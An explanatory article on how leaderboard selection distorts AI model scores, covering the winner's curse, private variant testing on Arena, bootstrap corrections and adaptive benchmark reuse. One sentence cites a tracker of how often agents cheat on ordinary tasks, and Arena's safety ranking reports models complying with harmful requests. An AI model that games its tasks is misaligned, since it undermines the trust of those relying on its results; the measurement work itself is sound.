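# Selection effects when AI models are chosen by leaderboard scores

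## What does it mean to choose an AI model by its score?

A selection effect is a distortion in data caused by how someone chose the cases. For example, an economist who studies only the firms that survived a recession will misjudge what recessions do to firms. AI models, the trained programs behind chatbots and coding agents, are also selected several times. Developers can train many more models than outsiders ever see. At each step between training and use, someone compares the available models, often by test score, and keeps the best. Researchers, regulators and customers then study the ones that remain.

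People often choose a model by its capability score, which measures how well the model does its work. They may look at safety only afterwards, to check whether the model they already want is acceptable. It takes some statistics to work out how informative a safety score is when the model was chosen for another reason.

### Benchmarks and scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues divide a benchmark into a test dataset kept apart from the training data, one or more tasks that the dataset represents, and a metric that turns success and failure into numbers, usually just one. HarmBench is a simple example, with 400 harmful requests on subjects such as cybercrime and chemical weapons, and a classifier (a second program) that judges each reply safe or unsafe. The version in Stanford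 AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* contains 32,400 judged replies from 81 models.

A leaderboard is a public ranking of models by benchmark score or by users' votes. The best-known voting leaderboard is Arena, which began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. A user types a prompt, gets answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. Arena computes each model's rating from these votes, adjusting for the strength of its opponents.

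A capability score measures how well a model performs tasks. For example, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 (max), released in November 2026, scores 65 on the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, the highest of 74 models (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*). The current version of this composite index is a weighted sum of scores from nine evaluations (Artificial Analysis, 2026). One of them, FrontierCode 2.0, has 132 programming tasks and counts for 15% of the total.

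A score applies to a model at a particular setting, on a particular mix of tests. On Artificial Analysis' index, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, for ten times the cost per task. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 66 on 1 September 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index but costs 20% more* (2026). A week later it scored 53, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis had revised its mix of tests twice that week, and the second revision made the programming tasks harder. The choice of benchmark can also change which model ranks first. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra behind Claude Fable 5.2, but Kan, Megalaa and colleagues ranked it first on their own 206 tasks in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026).

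A safety score measures how well a model avoids harmful or unwanted behaviour, and here a higher score always means a safer model. Published figures often measure how frequently a model misbehaves, so a higher figure means a less safe model. On 3 December 2026 Arena released its first safety ranking for agents, models that carry out tasks with tools. *Arena首份智能体安全榜* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Arena gave every model 735 harmful requests from real conversations, five times each, in an environment cut off from the internet. Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, complied in 3.6% of runs, the lowest share. Subtracting from 100 gives it a safety score of 96.4. MiniMax M3.1 Flash complied most often, in 44.2% of runs, and gets 55.8. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* likewise lists the share of runs in which an agent cheated on an ordinary task,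 which was 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Correlating such figures with capability without first reversing them gives a result with the wrong sign.

A safety score depends on what its designers choose to measure. A model that refused every request would get a perfect score on HarmBench but be useless. To address this, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, giving more weight to the refusals. Two safety scores can therefore rank the same models differently even if neither contains a mistake.

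The models a study includes, called its panel, also matter. Arena's safety panel has 15 models, all with open weights, meaning that anyone can download and run them. It leaves commercial models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini for later, so the ranking only compares open models with one another.

### Who chooses, and what outsiders see

The developer makes the first choices, deciding which training run to continue and which checkpoint to keep. A run is one complete training process, with its own data order, settings and random seed (the number that fixes the chance elements of training). Two runs that differ only in the seed can produce somewhat different models. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during a run. Eriksson and colleagues note that benchmarks are cheap enough that developers may use them regularly throughout development, so scores are available when the developer makes these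 choices.

Outsiders normally see only the released model and comparisons between it and its predecessors. For instance, Anthropic compared the safety of Claude Mythos 5.1 with that of Claude Mythos 5 and found mixed results. The newer model rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but it responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. This is useful to a customer who is thinking of upgrading, but it doesn't show how the new model compares with any checkpoints the company passed over.

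The provider, the organisation that offers the model to the public, makes the next choice, though it is often the same company as the developer. It may have several finished variants, which differ in tone, length of answer or final training, and it tests them before publishing one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Arena let some providers do this testing on the leaderboard itself, under false names, and publish only the best result. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in a single month before the release of its Llama 4 models. This is hidden selection, which means choosing the best of several privately tested variants without disclosing the others. Outsiders saw one entry with one rating, and they had no guarantee that the version on the leaderboard was the one the public could use.

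A developer can have a model tested before release without using the scores to choose among variants. Artificial Analysis evaluated Claude Fable 5.1 for Anthropic before the launch, but this doesn't imply that Anthropic had several variants and dropped the weaker ones. An outsider who sees only the published score can't tell whether this kind of selection took place.

The buyer, whether a company, a public body or a single programmer, chooses last, by deciding which vendor's model to use. Leaderboards exist partly to help with this decision. The home page of Artificial Analysis, *AI Model & API Providers Analysis*, offers help in choosing a model and has a recommender that weighs intelligence, speed and cost. The company's new safety index is also meant to help buyers choose, so some may now select on safety as well.

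A careful buyer can also run a private test. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes how the research organisation Epoch AI tried six models on its own work tasks. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's own capability index, met the standard it sets for an employee. Buyers rarely publish such tests, so outsiders may learn which model a company uses but seldom which ones it tried and rejected.

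At each of these points, somebody chooses from a candidate pool, which includes any models that are never published. The models that remain, which outsiders see, are the selected set. In Meta's case, the pool held at least 27 variants, and the selected set was whatever Meta then released. The models that providers publish become the pool from which buyers choose, so a model in use at a bank has been selected three times. Leaderboards can add a fourth selection by dropping models. Singh and colleagues found that Arena had quietly retired 205 of the 243 public models they examined.

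### Eight invented models

To illustrate the statistics, here is a pool of eight imaginary candidate models, with both scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Capability | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 78 |
| B | 64 | 74 |
| C | 58 | 82 |
| D | 52 | 76 |
| E | 48 | 70 |
| F | 42 | 56 |
| G | 36 | 66 |
| H | 30 | 58 |

The average capability is 50 and the average safety is 70. The standard deviation measures how widely the models' scores spread around the average. It is calculated by squaring each model's distance from the average, adding up the squares, dividing the total by one less than the number of models, and taking the square root. The standard deviation is 13.8 points for capability and 9.4 for safety.

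Pearson correlation measures how closely two columns follow a straight line together. It runs from −1 (one falls exactly as the other rises) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to +1. For each model, multiply its distance from the average capability by its distance from the average safety. Model A is 20 points above one average and 8 above the other, which gives 160. The eight products add up to 732. The squared distances add up to 1,328 for capability and 616 for safety, and the correlation is

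r = 732 / √(1,328 × 616) = 0.81.

In this pool, the more capable models tend to be safer. Spearman correlation applies the same calculation to ranks instead of scores. A ranks first in capability and second in safety, B ranks second and fourth, and so on. Here it is also 0.81. The two measures differ when a single extreme model raises or lowers the Pearson correlation, or when the relation is curved.

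The regression slope is more practical because it estimates how many points of safety go with one more point of capability. Dividing 732 by 1,328 gives a slope of 0.55. If two models are ten points apart in capability, we would expect the more capable one to score five or six points higher on safety. Unlike a correlation, a slope has units. Two pools can have the same slope but quite different correlations if the models lie close to the line in one and far from it in the other.

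Suppose a buyer keeps A, B and C, the top three models by capability, and everyone else sees only those. Among these three, the Pearson and Spearman correlations are both −0.50, and the slope is −0.33. The scores are the same as before, but a reader who sees only these three rows would conclude that greater capability reduces safety.

Part of this change is expected. The standard deviation of capability has shrunk from 13.8 points to 6, and when models hardly differ in capability, capability can't explain much of the difference in their safety. The negative sign is due more to chance, because there are only three models. If the two scores were independent and normally distributed, a set of three models would still show a correlation stronger than 0.5, positive or negative, two times out of three. With model D back in the set, the correlation is −0.08.

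Luck also affects each score, and the standard error measures how much. It is how far one model's score would typically move if someone repeated the test with fresh tasks of the same kind, whereas the standard deviation describes how far the models differ from one another. For a benchmark of n pass-or-fail tasks on which a model succeeds with probability p, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). Claude Opus 5.5 leads FrontierCode 2.0 with 46%. With one attempt at each of 132 tasks, that score would have a standard error of 4.3 percentage points, about the same as its lead over the next models, which have 42%. Artificial Analysis runs each task three times, which reduces the error somewhat, but by less than using three times as many tasks would.

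Other leads are more solid. EconoTimes' *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops 3D Scene Benchmark With 1,271 Elo* (2026) gives a 95% interval of 1,246 to 1,297 for the model's rating. Such an interval extends about two standard errors to each side, so one standard error is roughly 13 points. The next model on the list at the time was 67 points behind. Readers often have no such error estimate. *Measuring what matters* (Bean, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences and found that only 16% used statistical tests when comparing models.

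### Three questions to keep apart

Model A's winning score of 70 may be inaccurate. If it came from 100 pass-or-fail tasks, its standard error would be 4.6 points, and A's six-point lead over B could easily be due to chance. The top-scoring model is also more likely than the others to have been lucky, a tendency known as the winner's curse. A fresh test of model A would help show whether its score is right, and would require no knowledge of safety.

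Selection can distort the correlation between the two scores even if every score is perfectly accurate. In the same error-free table, the correlation was 0.81 across all eight models and −0.50 across the top three. Selection can weaken a correlation by narrowing the spread of scores, which is called range restriction. It can also create a correlation where none existed if both traits affected which models were selected, which is called Berkson's paradox. Retesting model A would not fix either problem, because both depend on which models are in the pool.

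The answers to the other questions don't settle whether the chosen model is safe. In the invented pool, the three most capable models average 78 for safety, against 70 for all eight, even though capability and safety are negatively correlated among those three. A buyer who chooses model A still gets a less safe model than C. Whether 78 is good enough depends on what the failures are and what the model will be doing, and comparing models can't establish either. Kimi K3.1 Pro came second in Arena's safety ranking and still complied with about one harmful request in twelve. Across the panel, models complied in an average of 15% of single runs, but the figure rose to 28.8% when Arena counted all five tries at the same request.

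## How far does the top score overstate the winning model?

Suppose a developer has ten equally good candidate models, each of which would solve 80% of all possible tasks of a certain kind. The benchmark contains only 500 of those tasks, so each score has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or 1.8 percentage points. Some models will score 78% or 79% and others 81% or 82%. The developer picks the model with the highest score, typically about 83%, and publishes that figure. Each score was an unbiased estimate before the choice, but the winner came first through luck, and we would expect it to score 80% on 500 new tasks.

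The top score tends to overstate the winning model's true performance, an effect called the winner's curse. It affects any score used for selection, including safety scores. Its size depends on the scores' standard error, the number of candidates and how correlated their errors are.

### The formula

If N models are equally good and their errors are independent, the winner's score is too high by e(N) standard errors, on average. Here e(N) is the expected maximum of N independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It grows slowly, from 0.56 for two draws to 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for 100. For the ten models above, the average overstatement is 1.8 × 1.54, or about 2.8 points.

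Errors are rarely independent, because all the models attempt the same tasks. If a benchmark happens to contain many tasks that suit one developer's models, all of that developer's candidates score too high together. This shared luck doesn't help any candidate to beat the others. To separate it out, write each model's error as

error = SE × (√ρ × shared luck + √(1 − ρ) × own luck),

where SE is the standard error, ρ is the correlation between two models' errors, and both kinds of luck are standard normal. The square roots keep the total error the same size whatever the value of ρ. Shared luck is the same for every candidate and averages out to zero over many possible benchmarks, so only the models' own luck inflates the maximum. The expected overstatement is therefore

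SE × √(1 − ρ) × e(N).

If the ten models' errors correlate at 0.9, √(1 − ρ) is 0.32 and the overstatement falls from 2.8 points to 0.9. The table gives the overstatement in percentage points for other cases, again with 500 tasks and models that solve 80% of them.

| Candidates | Independent errors | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
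| 27 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 4.5 | 3.2 | 1.4 |

Going from 10 candidates to 100 increases the overstatement by less than two thirds. Adding tasks reduces it slowly. The standard error falls with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving the overstatement takes four times as many tasks.

These figures are upper limits, because real candidates are not equally good. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) simulated two models with independent results on 500 tasks. When their true success rates were 50% and 50.5%, the winner's score was 1.2 points too high on average, and the worse model won 43% of the time. When the rates were 50% and 60%, the overstatement was less than 0.01 points, because the better model almost always won whether or not it was lucky.

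### Correcting a published leaderboard

The formula can't be applied directly to a real leaderboard, because the models differ by unknown amounts and their errors correlate to different degrees. Xu and colleagues instead estimate the overstatement from the leaderboard's results. Their method, RULER (Rank Uncertainty and Leaderboard Evaluation Report), applies a bootstrap to a table of which models solved which tasks. A bootstrap draws new samples from the available data as if they were the whole population. For SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects, the steps are as follows.

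1. Draw 268 of the 500 tasks at random, allowing repeats. (268 is 500 to the power of 0.9, rounded down.)
2. Score every model on these tasks and rank the models.
3. Take the winner and subtract its score on all 500 tasks from its score on the 268. The full score stands in for the model's true level, so the difference represents luck.
4. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences.
5. Multiply the average by √(268/500), or 0.73, because scores on 268 tasks are noisier than scores on 500.
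6. Subtract the result from the leader's published score.

The same procedure gives a correction for second place, third place and so on. Each draw takes a task together with every model's result on it, so models that tend to fail on the same tasks still do so in the new samples. This accounts for the correlation between models' results without requiring an estimate of it.

An ordinary bootstrap would draw a full 500 tasks each time. But the gaps between the published scores are partly due to luck, and the ordinary bootstrap treats them as real. A model with a lucky lead therefore wins too many of the resamples, and the correction comes out too small. Smaller samples are noisier, so models with nearly equal scores change places more often, as equally good models would. If the samples are too small, however, the noise also hides real differences. In the simulation with a ten-point gap, where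 there was almost nothing to correct, the method still subtracted 0.18 points.

Xu and colleagues applied RULER to 14 benchmarks and found that the leader's score was too high by 0.09 to 3.86 points. The correction was more than one point in seven of the 14. This table shows five of them.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Leader's score | Corrected score | Models in top tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
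| LiveBench, following instructions | 50 | 81 | 86.8 | 82.9 | 19 |
| Tau2, airline customer service | 50 | 7 | 69.0 | 65.9 | 5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2 | 78.3 | 13 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | 208 | 77.8 | 77.3 | 3 |
| WildBench v2 | 988 | 63 | 79.8 | 79.7 | 2 |

The two benchmarks with only 50 tasks have the largest corrections. On SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, two entries shared the lead at 79.2%. The correction there is 0.9 points, only about half a standard error, even though there were 173 entries. Most of them were too far behind to win by luck, and several of the top entries used the same model, Claude 4.5 Opus, with different software around it.

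A correction of 0.9 points is about the size of a typical increase in this leaderboard's top score. The top score rose 13 times during 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9. In those seven cases, the new model may have beaten the previous leader only by chance.

The resamples also show how uncertain the ranking is. The two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of them, and the third-placed entry in 26.4%. For each model, Xu and colleagues find the range of ranks that covers at least 80% of its resamples, which for both leaders runs from first to sixth. They then go down the leaderboard and put models in the same tier as long as all their ranges share at least one rank. On SWE-bench Verified this puts 13 models in the top tier, or 24 if the ranges must cover at least 95% of resamples.

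Giving the winners new tasks would test the correction most directly. Xu and colleagues approximated this by randomly splitting each benchmark's tasks into two halves, choosing a winner on one half and scoring it on the other, 200 times per benchmark. On average, the winner's score on the first half was off by 2.38 points before correction and 0.73 after. The winner's curse is larger here than on the full benchmark because each half has fewer tasks. They also simulated benchmarks resembling SWE-bench Verified, where they knew every model's true level, and the correction reduced the average overstatement from 1.41 points to 0.21.

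But any single corrected score is still uncertain. In the same simulation, the typical error of the winner's score fell only from 1.97 points to 1.55, because the correction removes the average effect of selection, not the luck of a particular winner. The size of the correction also depends on the resampling method. When Xu and colleagues compared different ways of resampling tasks from the 12 software projects, they got corrections of 1.1 to 1.2 points for the SWE-bench Verified leaders instead of 0.9. It is safe to conclude that 79.2% was about a point too high, but not that the true figure was 78.3%.

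RULER also treats the published models as the whole candidate pool. If a provider tested 20 variants and submitted one, the other 19 are missing from the table, and resampling tasks cannot recover their scores.

### Private variants on Arena

Much of the evidence about missing variants comes from Singh and colleagues, who studied two million comparisons on Arena between January 2024 and April 2025, covering models from 42 providers. They also collected 5,800 comparisons from the site in the first three months of 2025 and traced the anonymous models to their providers. They found 27 private variants from Meta, ten from Google, one from the start-up Reka and none from a university. Meta had 16 more on Arena's separate leaderboard for models that interpret images, for a total of 43. Singh and colleagues report that Meta then published one model, which entered the main leaderboard in second place.

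Singh and colleagues also have indirect evidence that the practice is older. A Google model took first place on 14 November 2024, OpenAI overtook it on 20 November, and a different Google model took the lead a day later. They think a provider is unlikely to top the leaderboard twice within a week unless it is testing several variants at once. This is plausible, but it doesn't show how many variants there were.

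Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on Arena, and they began the study because Cohere's model seemed to appear in too few comparisons. They found that on some days a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of all comparisons, while the highest figure for Reka was 3.3%. More comparisons reduce the standard error. They also give a provider more user prompts to train on, and that training can raise its scores independently of luck.

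Singh and colleagues argue that choosing the best of N variants breaks Arena's assumption that each rating is an unbiased estimate of one model's skill. They simulated a family of variants with an average rating of 1,200 and looked at how high the best one scored. They report a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in a summary of findings, but only about 50 points from 20 variants in the main text. In another simulation, a provider whose models were weaker on average overtook a stronger competitor by testing several variants and publishing the best, while the competitor submitted only one.

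They then tried it on the real leaderboard in March 2025, submitting two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B under different names without telling Arena that they were the same. One copy got a rating of 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four models between them. They also submitted two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B, both of them strong candidates for release. These got 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

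Arena's operators replied that the effect was much smaller. By their calculation, a provider that tests 50 variants with 3,000 votes each gains about 11 points, and the gain shrinks towards zero as users cast new votes after the release. They pointed out that the confidence intervals of the two identical copies overlapped. They also denied that the policy was secret or favoured large companies, saying they had published it in March 2024 and any provider could use it.

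The technical note *Feedback on Figure 7* criticises the simulation in more detail. It objects that the plot only showed the maximum of random numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and that the distribution's spread, which Singh and colleagues had chosen arbitrarily, determined the result. The note's own simulation, which used identical models and real Arena data, produced a gain about a tenth of what Singh and colleagues had claimed. The note also accuses them of confusing real differences between variants, which a benchmark ought to find, with random error in the variants' ratings.

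### How much do the variants differ?

Suppose the variants' true ratings are normally distributed with standard deviation τ, and each measured rating has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. The measured ratings then have a standard deviation of √(τ² + σ²). On average, the best of N variants leads the average variant by e(N) × √(τ² + σ²), where e(N) is the expected maximum of N independent standard normal draws. A share σ²/(τ² + σ²) of this expected lead is luck, and the rest is a real difference in rating.

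The identical Aya copies had 95% intervals of about 21 points on each side, so the standard error was roughly ten points. With that error, a provider that publishes the best of 27 variants can expect it to lead the average variant by the following number of rating points.

| True spread of the variants (τ) | Lead | Real part | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (identical copies) | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 10 | 28 | 14 | 14 |
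| 30 | 63 | 57 | 6 |

When the variants differ more, the provider gains more from private testing, but the published rating is more accurate. Singh and colleagues' 50-point gain from 20 variants implies a measured spread of about 27 points. If the standard error was ten points, only about seven of the 50 points were luck. Arena's 11-point gain is for identical variants, where the whole gain is luck, so both figures could be right.

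The experiments on the real leaderboard fit this account. The 17-point gap between the identical copies is about 1.1 times the standard error of the difference, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The 38-point gap between the two versions of the larger model is 2.2 standard errors, so some of it is probably real. Measuring how much Meta's 27 variants differed would require Meta's private ratings, because one pair of models isn't enough.

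Arena's calculation also depends on the number of votes. The standard error falls with the square root of the number of votes, so a gain of 11 points at 3,000 votes would be about 19 at 1,000. Even 11 points can matter when ratings are close together. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that Arena's top model beat the one in 20th place only 58% of the time. That corresponds to a difference of about 56 points, or an average of about three points per place, so gaining 11 points by chance would move a model up three or four places.

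Hays and colleagues studied a related practice, in which a provider openly enters several copies of the same model and benefits from whichever does best. In simulations based on Arena's ratings of 1 January 2026, some models rose seven places or more when their provider entered one extra copy. The effect was larger on specialised leaderboards with few votes. They propose that providers rank their own models, and that no model may score higher than one its provider ranked above it. A provider that enters two identical copies would have to rank one first without knowing which will score higher. The first copy keeps its own score and the second can't exceed it, so the second gives the provider no extra chance of a high score.

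Users benefit from real differences between variants only if the provider releases the variant it tested. In April 2025, Arena explained that the Llama 4 Maverick model on its leaderboard was a version that Meta had customised to appeal to human voters. Arena criticised Meta for not making this clearer and promised to add the public version to the leaderboard (statement quoted in Willison (2025)). The customised version may have deserved its rating, but people who downloaded Llama 4 Maverick got a different model.

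Arena still allows private testing. Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, as of October 2026, a provider may test several unreleased variants under anonymous labels. Arena collects at least 1,000 votes for each variant, unless the provider withdraws it first, then reports the result privately and removes the model. If the provider later releases the model, Arena marks its score as preliminary until it has enough fresh votes. Arena introduced this label on 18 September 2025, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. The rules are stricter for models that Arena offers to the public shortly before their official release. The provider must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model, and Arena removes the entry if it doesn't.

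Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every result permanently, including those of private variants, and to limit the number of variants, for example to three at a time per provider. Arena's current rules include neither measure. A reader who sees the preliminary label knows that the provider tested this model privately, but not how many others it tested.

Fresh votes correct for luck if Arena uses only those votes. Hays and colleagues point out that a provider gains nothing from lucky private votes if those votes don't count towards the public rating. If Arena pools old and new votes, the effect of luck shrinks more gradually, and half of it remains when there are as many new votes as old. The rules don't specify which method Arena uses once the label is gone.

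### What a lead is worth when the variants are secret

Most benchmarks keep the same tasks and have no equivalent of fresh votes, so a lucky score stays on the leaderboard. To correct it with the formula, an outsider would need to know how many variants the provider tested and how their errors correlate. Providers normally publish neither. Outsiders can't infer the number of variants tested in private from the number of models on the leaderboard, and they would need task-by-task results for the rejected variants to calculate the correlation.

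Studying public models only helps a little in estimating how strongly the scores of a company's variants correlate. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, trained six families of variants themselves. In the five families trained on example answers, the median correlation between variants' scores ranged from 0.42 to 0.58. In the sixth, trained on preferences between answers, it was 0.81. An outsider who doesn't know how a company made its variants can't tell which of these results is closer to the correlation between that company's variants.

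Yang and Chen therefore ask a different question: how many hidden variants could there have been before a published lead stops being convincing? They start with a model that leads a competitor from another provider. Then they assume the least favourable case in which the lead is pure luck, namely that the provider tested k variants and all were exactly as good as the competitor. The probability that the best of them would lead by more than m is

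P = E[1 − Φ((m − G) / √(1 − ρ))^k].

Here m is the lead in units of one model's standard error, and ρ is the correlation between the variants' scores. G is the luck shared by all the variants' leads, including the competitor's luck. Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal draw is below x. For a given G, the part after the minus sign is the probability that all k variants stay below m, so subtracting it from one gives the probability that at least one exceeds m. E averages over G.

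For each value of ρ, Yang and Chen find the largest k that keeps this probability at or below 5%. They call the plot of these values against ρ a sensitivity curve. If the curve is at 17 when ρ is 0.56, the lead is convincing as long as the provider tested no more than 17 variants and every pair of them correlated at 0.56 or more. The minimum correlation matters rather than the average because a provider with many near-copies and one very different variant has a high average, but that variant still gives it an extra chance at a lucky score.

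For example, the top model in the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking of open models, led its competitor by 2.61 standard errors. If the provider tested only that model, chance would produce such a lead less than 1% of the time. If it tested 27 variants, as Meta did on Arena, the lead is convincing only if every pair of variants correlated at 0.69 or more. That threshold rises to 0.85 when Yang and Chen allow for errors in the other quantities they estimated. The figure of 27 is hypothetical for this provider, and they have no evidence that it tested that many variants.

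The right correlation to use depends on how a leaderboard combines its benchmarks. Yang and Chen show this with five variants of a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on MMLU (14,042 multiple-choice questions) and GSM8K (1,319 school mathematics problems). When all the questions are pooled, the correlation between which ones two variants get right is 0.90. But the Open LLM Leaderboard ranks models by the plain average of their benchmark scores, so a small benchmark counts as much as a large one. The correlation between the variants' errors in such an average is only 0.46.

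The gap arises because GSM8K has only 9% of the questions but contributes 91% of the random error in the average. Its score is based on 1,319 problems, so it is much noisier than MMLU's, which is based on 14,042. The variants' results correlate at 0.94 on MMLU but only 0.40 on GSM8K, so the overall correlation is 0.90 when weighted by questions and 0.46 when weighted by error. The corresponding values of √(1 − ρ) in the formula for the winner's curse are 0.32 and 0.73. Using the pooled correlation of 0.90 would therefore underestimate the overstatement by more than half.

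Even the 0.46 correlation is based on the assumption that a new version of MMLU would have new questions on the same 57 subjects. Yang and Chen also calculated the correlation if the subjects could have been different. MMLU then contributes much more of the random error, and the correlation rises to 0.92. Both figures are valid under their own assumptions about what would change if the test were repeated.

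For most places on the leaderboard, hidden variants are a secondary problem. Yang and Chen compared each of the 395 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard with the one directly below it, which gives 394 comparisons. In 391 of them, the lead was too small to be convincing even if the provider had tested only one model. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors, whereas a standard one-sided test requires 1.64. With so many models, neighbours are bound to have similar scores. Moving up one place is therefore almost never evidence of a better model, though the leaderboard may still be useful for comparing models 100 places apart.

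Three leads passed the ordinary test, including the top model's. None passed Yang and Chen's version for 27 variants with a correlation of at least 0.56, in one case because their method didn't apply to two models with such similar errors. That lead, of 3.26 standard errors, did pass the cruder Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the probability of a chance result by the number of variants and works for any correlation. On the second version of the leaderboard, the fourth-placed model's lead of 3.01 standard errors passed every test. A large enough lead can therefore survive even pessimistic assumptions about hidden selection.

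Yang and Chen suggest that leaderboards ask providers for the number of candidate variants they had and for a record showing that they fixed the list before seeing any scores. The record matters because Yang and Chen's calculation only covers a fixed set of variants. If a provider uses scores to decide what to train next, later variants may improve on the benchmark's particular tasks without improving in general, and a count of the variants can't correct for that.

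## Does repeated testing on the same benchmark make its scores unreliable?

Developers test models on benchmarks during development. A developer might change the training data, run the benchmark, keep the change if the score rises, and use the result to decide what to try next. This is called adaptive reuse. It differs from a provider picking one of ten finished models, because those models' scores can't have influenced how they were built.

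A developer who repeatedly tests on the same benchmark can't tell real improvements from changes that only help on its particular tasks. The developer keeps both kinds of change in the next model, so gains due to luck can accumulate from round to round. Keeping the test items secret doesn't prevent this, because the developer learns a little about the hidden answers from every score.

### How wrong the scores can be

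Suppose first that k models are finished before anyone tests them on n items. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give the standard bound for this case: the probability that at least one score is wrong by more than ε is at most 2k × exp(−2ε²n). Setting this to 5% and solving for ε gives

ε = √(ln(40k) / (2n)).

Because k is inside a logarithm, testing many more models adds little error. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) calculated that 257,397 image classifiers of typical accuracy could share one test set of 50,000 images, with a 95% chance that every score would be within one percentage point of the classifier's true accuracy.

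If the tests are adaptive, the error can grow in proportion to √(k/n), which is much faster. Blum and Hardt demonstrate this with an attack on a test of yes-or-no questions:

1. Submit k sheets of random answers and look at their scores.
2. Throw away the sheets that scored below 50%.
3. For each question, submit the answer that most of the remaining sheets gave.

Each remaining sheet matches the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote adds up these small advantages. On new questions the final sheet would still score 50%. The table shows how large the errors become, in percentage points, on a test of 10,000 questions. The second column comes from the formula above, and the third from a normal approximation to the attack.

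| Submissions | Fixed models: limit on the error of every score (95%) | Attack: average overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 7.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.5 | 21.4 |

√(k/n) is also the most that any strategy can inflate a score, apart from a logarithmic factor. But real developers don't submit random answers, so we need experiments to find out how close ordinary development comes to this limit.

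### Early evidence and the Ladder

Some of the evidence predates language models. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, tuned the settings of a small classifier step by step, using a score calculated from only 64 examples. Averaged over 1,000 repetitions, the classifier's performance on new data improved for 30 to 40 steps and then slowly got worse, while the score used for tuning kept improving.

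They also measured how much better published results look when a classifier is tuned on data later used to test it. On 13 data sets, they tuned a classifier's two settings on all the data, then repeatedly split the data into training and test parts to estimate its error rate. They compared this estimate with one obtained by redoing the tuning for each split, using only the training part. Tuning on all the data made the error rate look lower on every data set, by a median of 0.2 percentage points and at most 1.2. These reductions are small, but many of the differences between competing methods were no larger.

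Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder to limit what competitors can learn from a leaderboard. The organiser chooses a step size, for example one percentage point, and uses it to handle each submission.

1. Score the submission on the hidden items.
2. Compare the result with the competitor's best published score.
3. If the new score is higher by more than the step size, round it to the nearest multiple of the step size and publish it.
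4. Otherwise, show the old best score again.

If a leaderboard updates a competitor's published score only when a submission beats their previous best by a minimum margin of one point, the score can change at most about 100 times, even after a million submissions. From an unsuccessful attempt, the competitor learns only that it was not a clear improvement. In another version, the organiser doesn't need to choose the margin, because a submission must beat the previous best by at least one standard error of the difference between them.

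The worst-case error now grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions, but the guarantee is loose, limiting the error only to about 16 points for 1,000 submissions on 10,000 items. The Ladder did better in Blum and Hardt's simulation of the attack, where its error was no larger than expected from fixed submissions. They also used the Ladder to rescore 1,785 submissions to a contest on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, and the top ten hardly changed. That contest had little overfitting, so the result shows that the Ladder does little harm but not that it was needed.

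Later work found weaknesses. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) showed that the number of test items needed is proportional to the number of accounts a competitor holds. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reported severe overfitting under the Ladder when the test set was small.

### New test images and Kaggle's private scores

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked two image benchmarks that researchers had reused for almost ten years. They collected 10,000 new images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10, using the original sources and labelling instructions, and retested a decade's worth of models on them. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10.

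The ranking of the models barely changed after these drops, which is evidence against overfitting as their cause. Overfitting should also have made later models lose the most, because their developers had seen more results from the old test, but higher-scoring models generally lost less. Each extra point on the old test went with 1.1 extra points on the new ImageNet test and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 test. The best CIFAR-10 model fell only from 98.4% to 95.5%, while a much older one fell from 88.5% to 77.5%.

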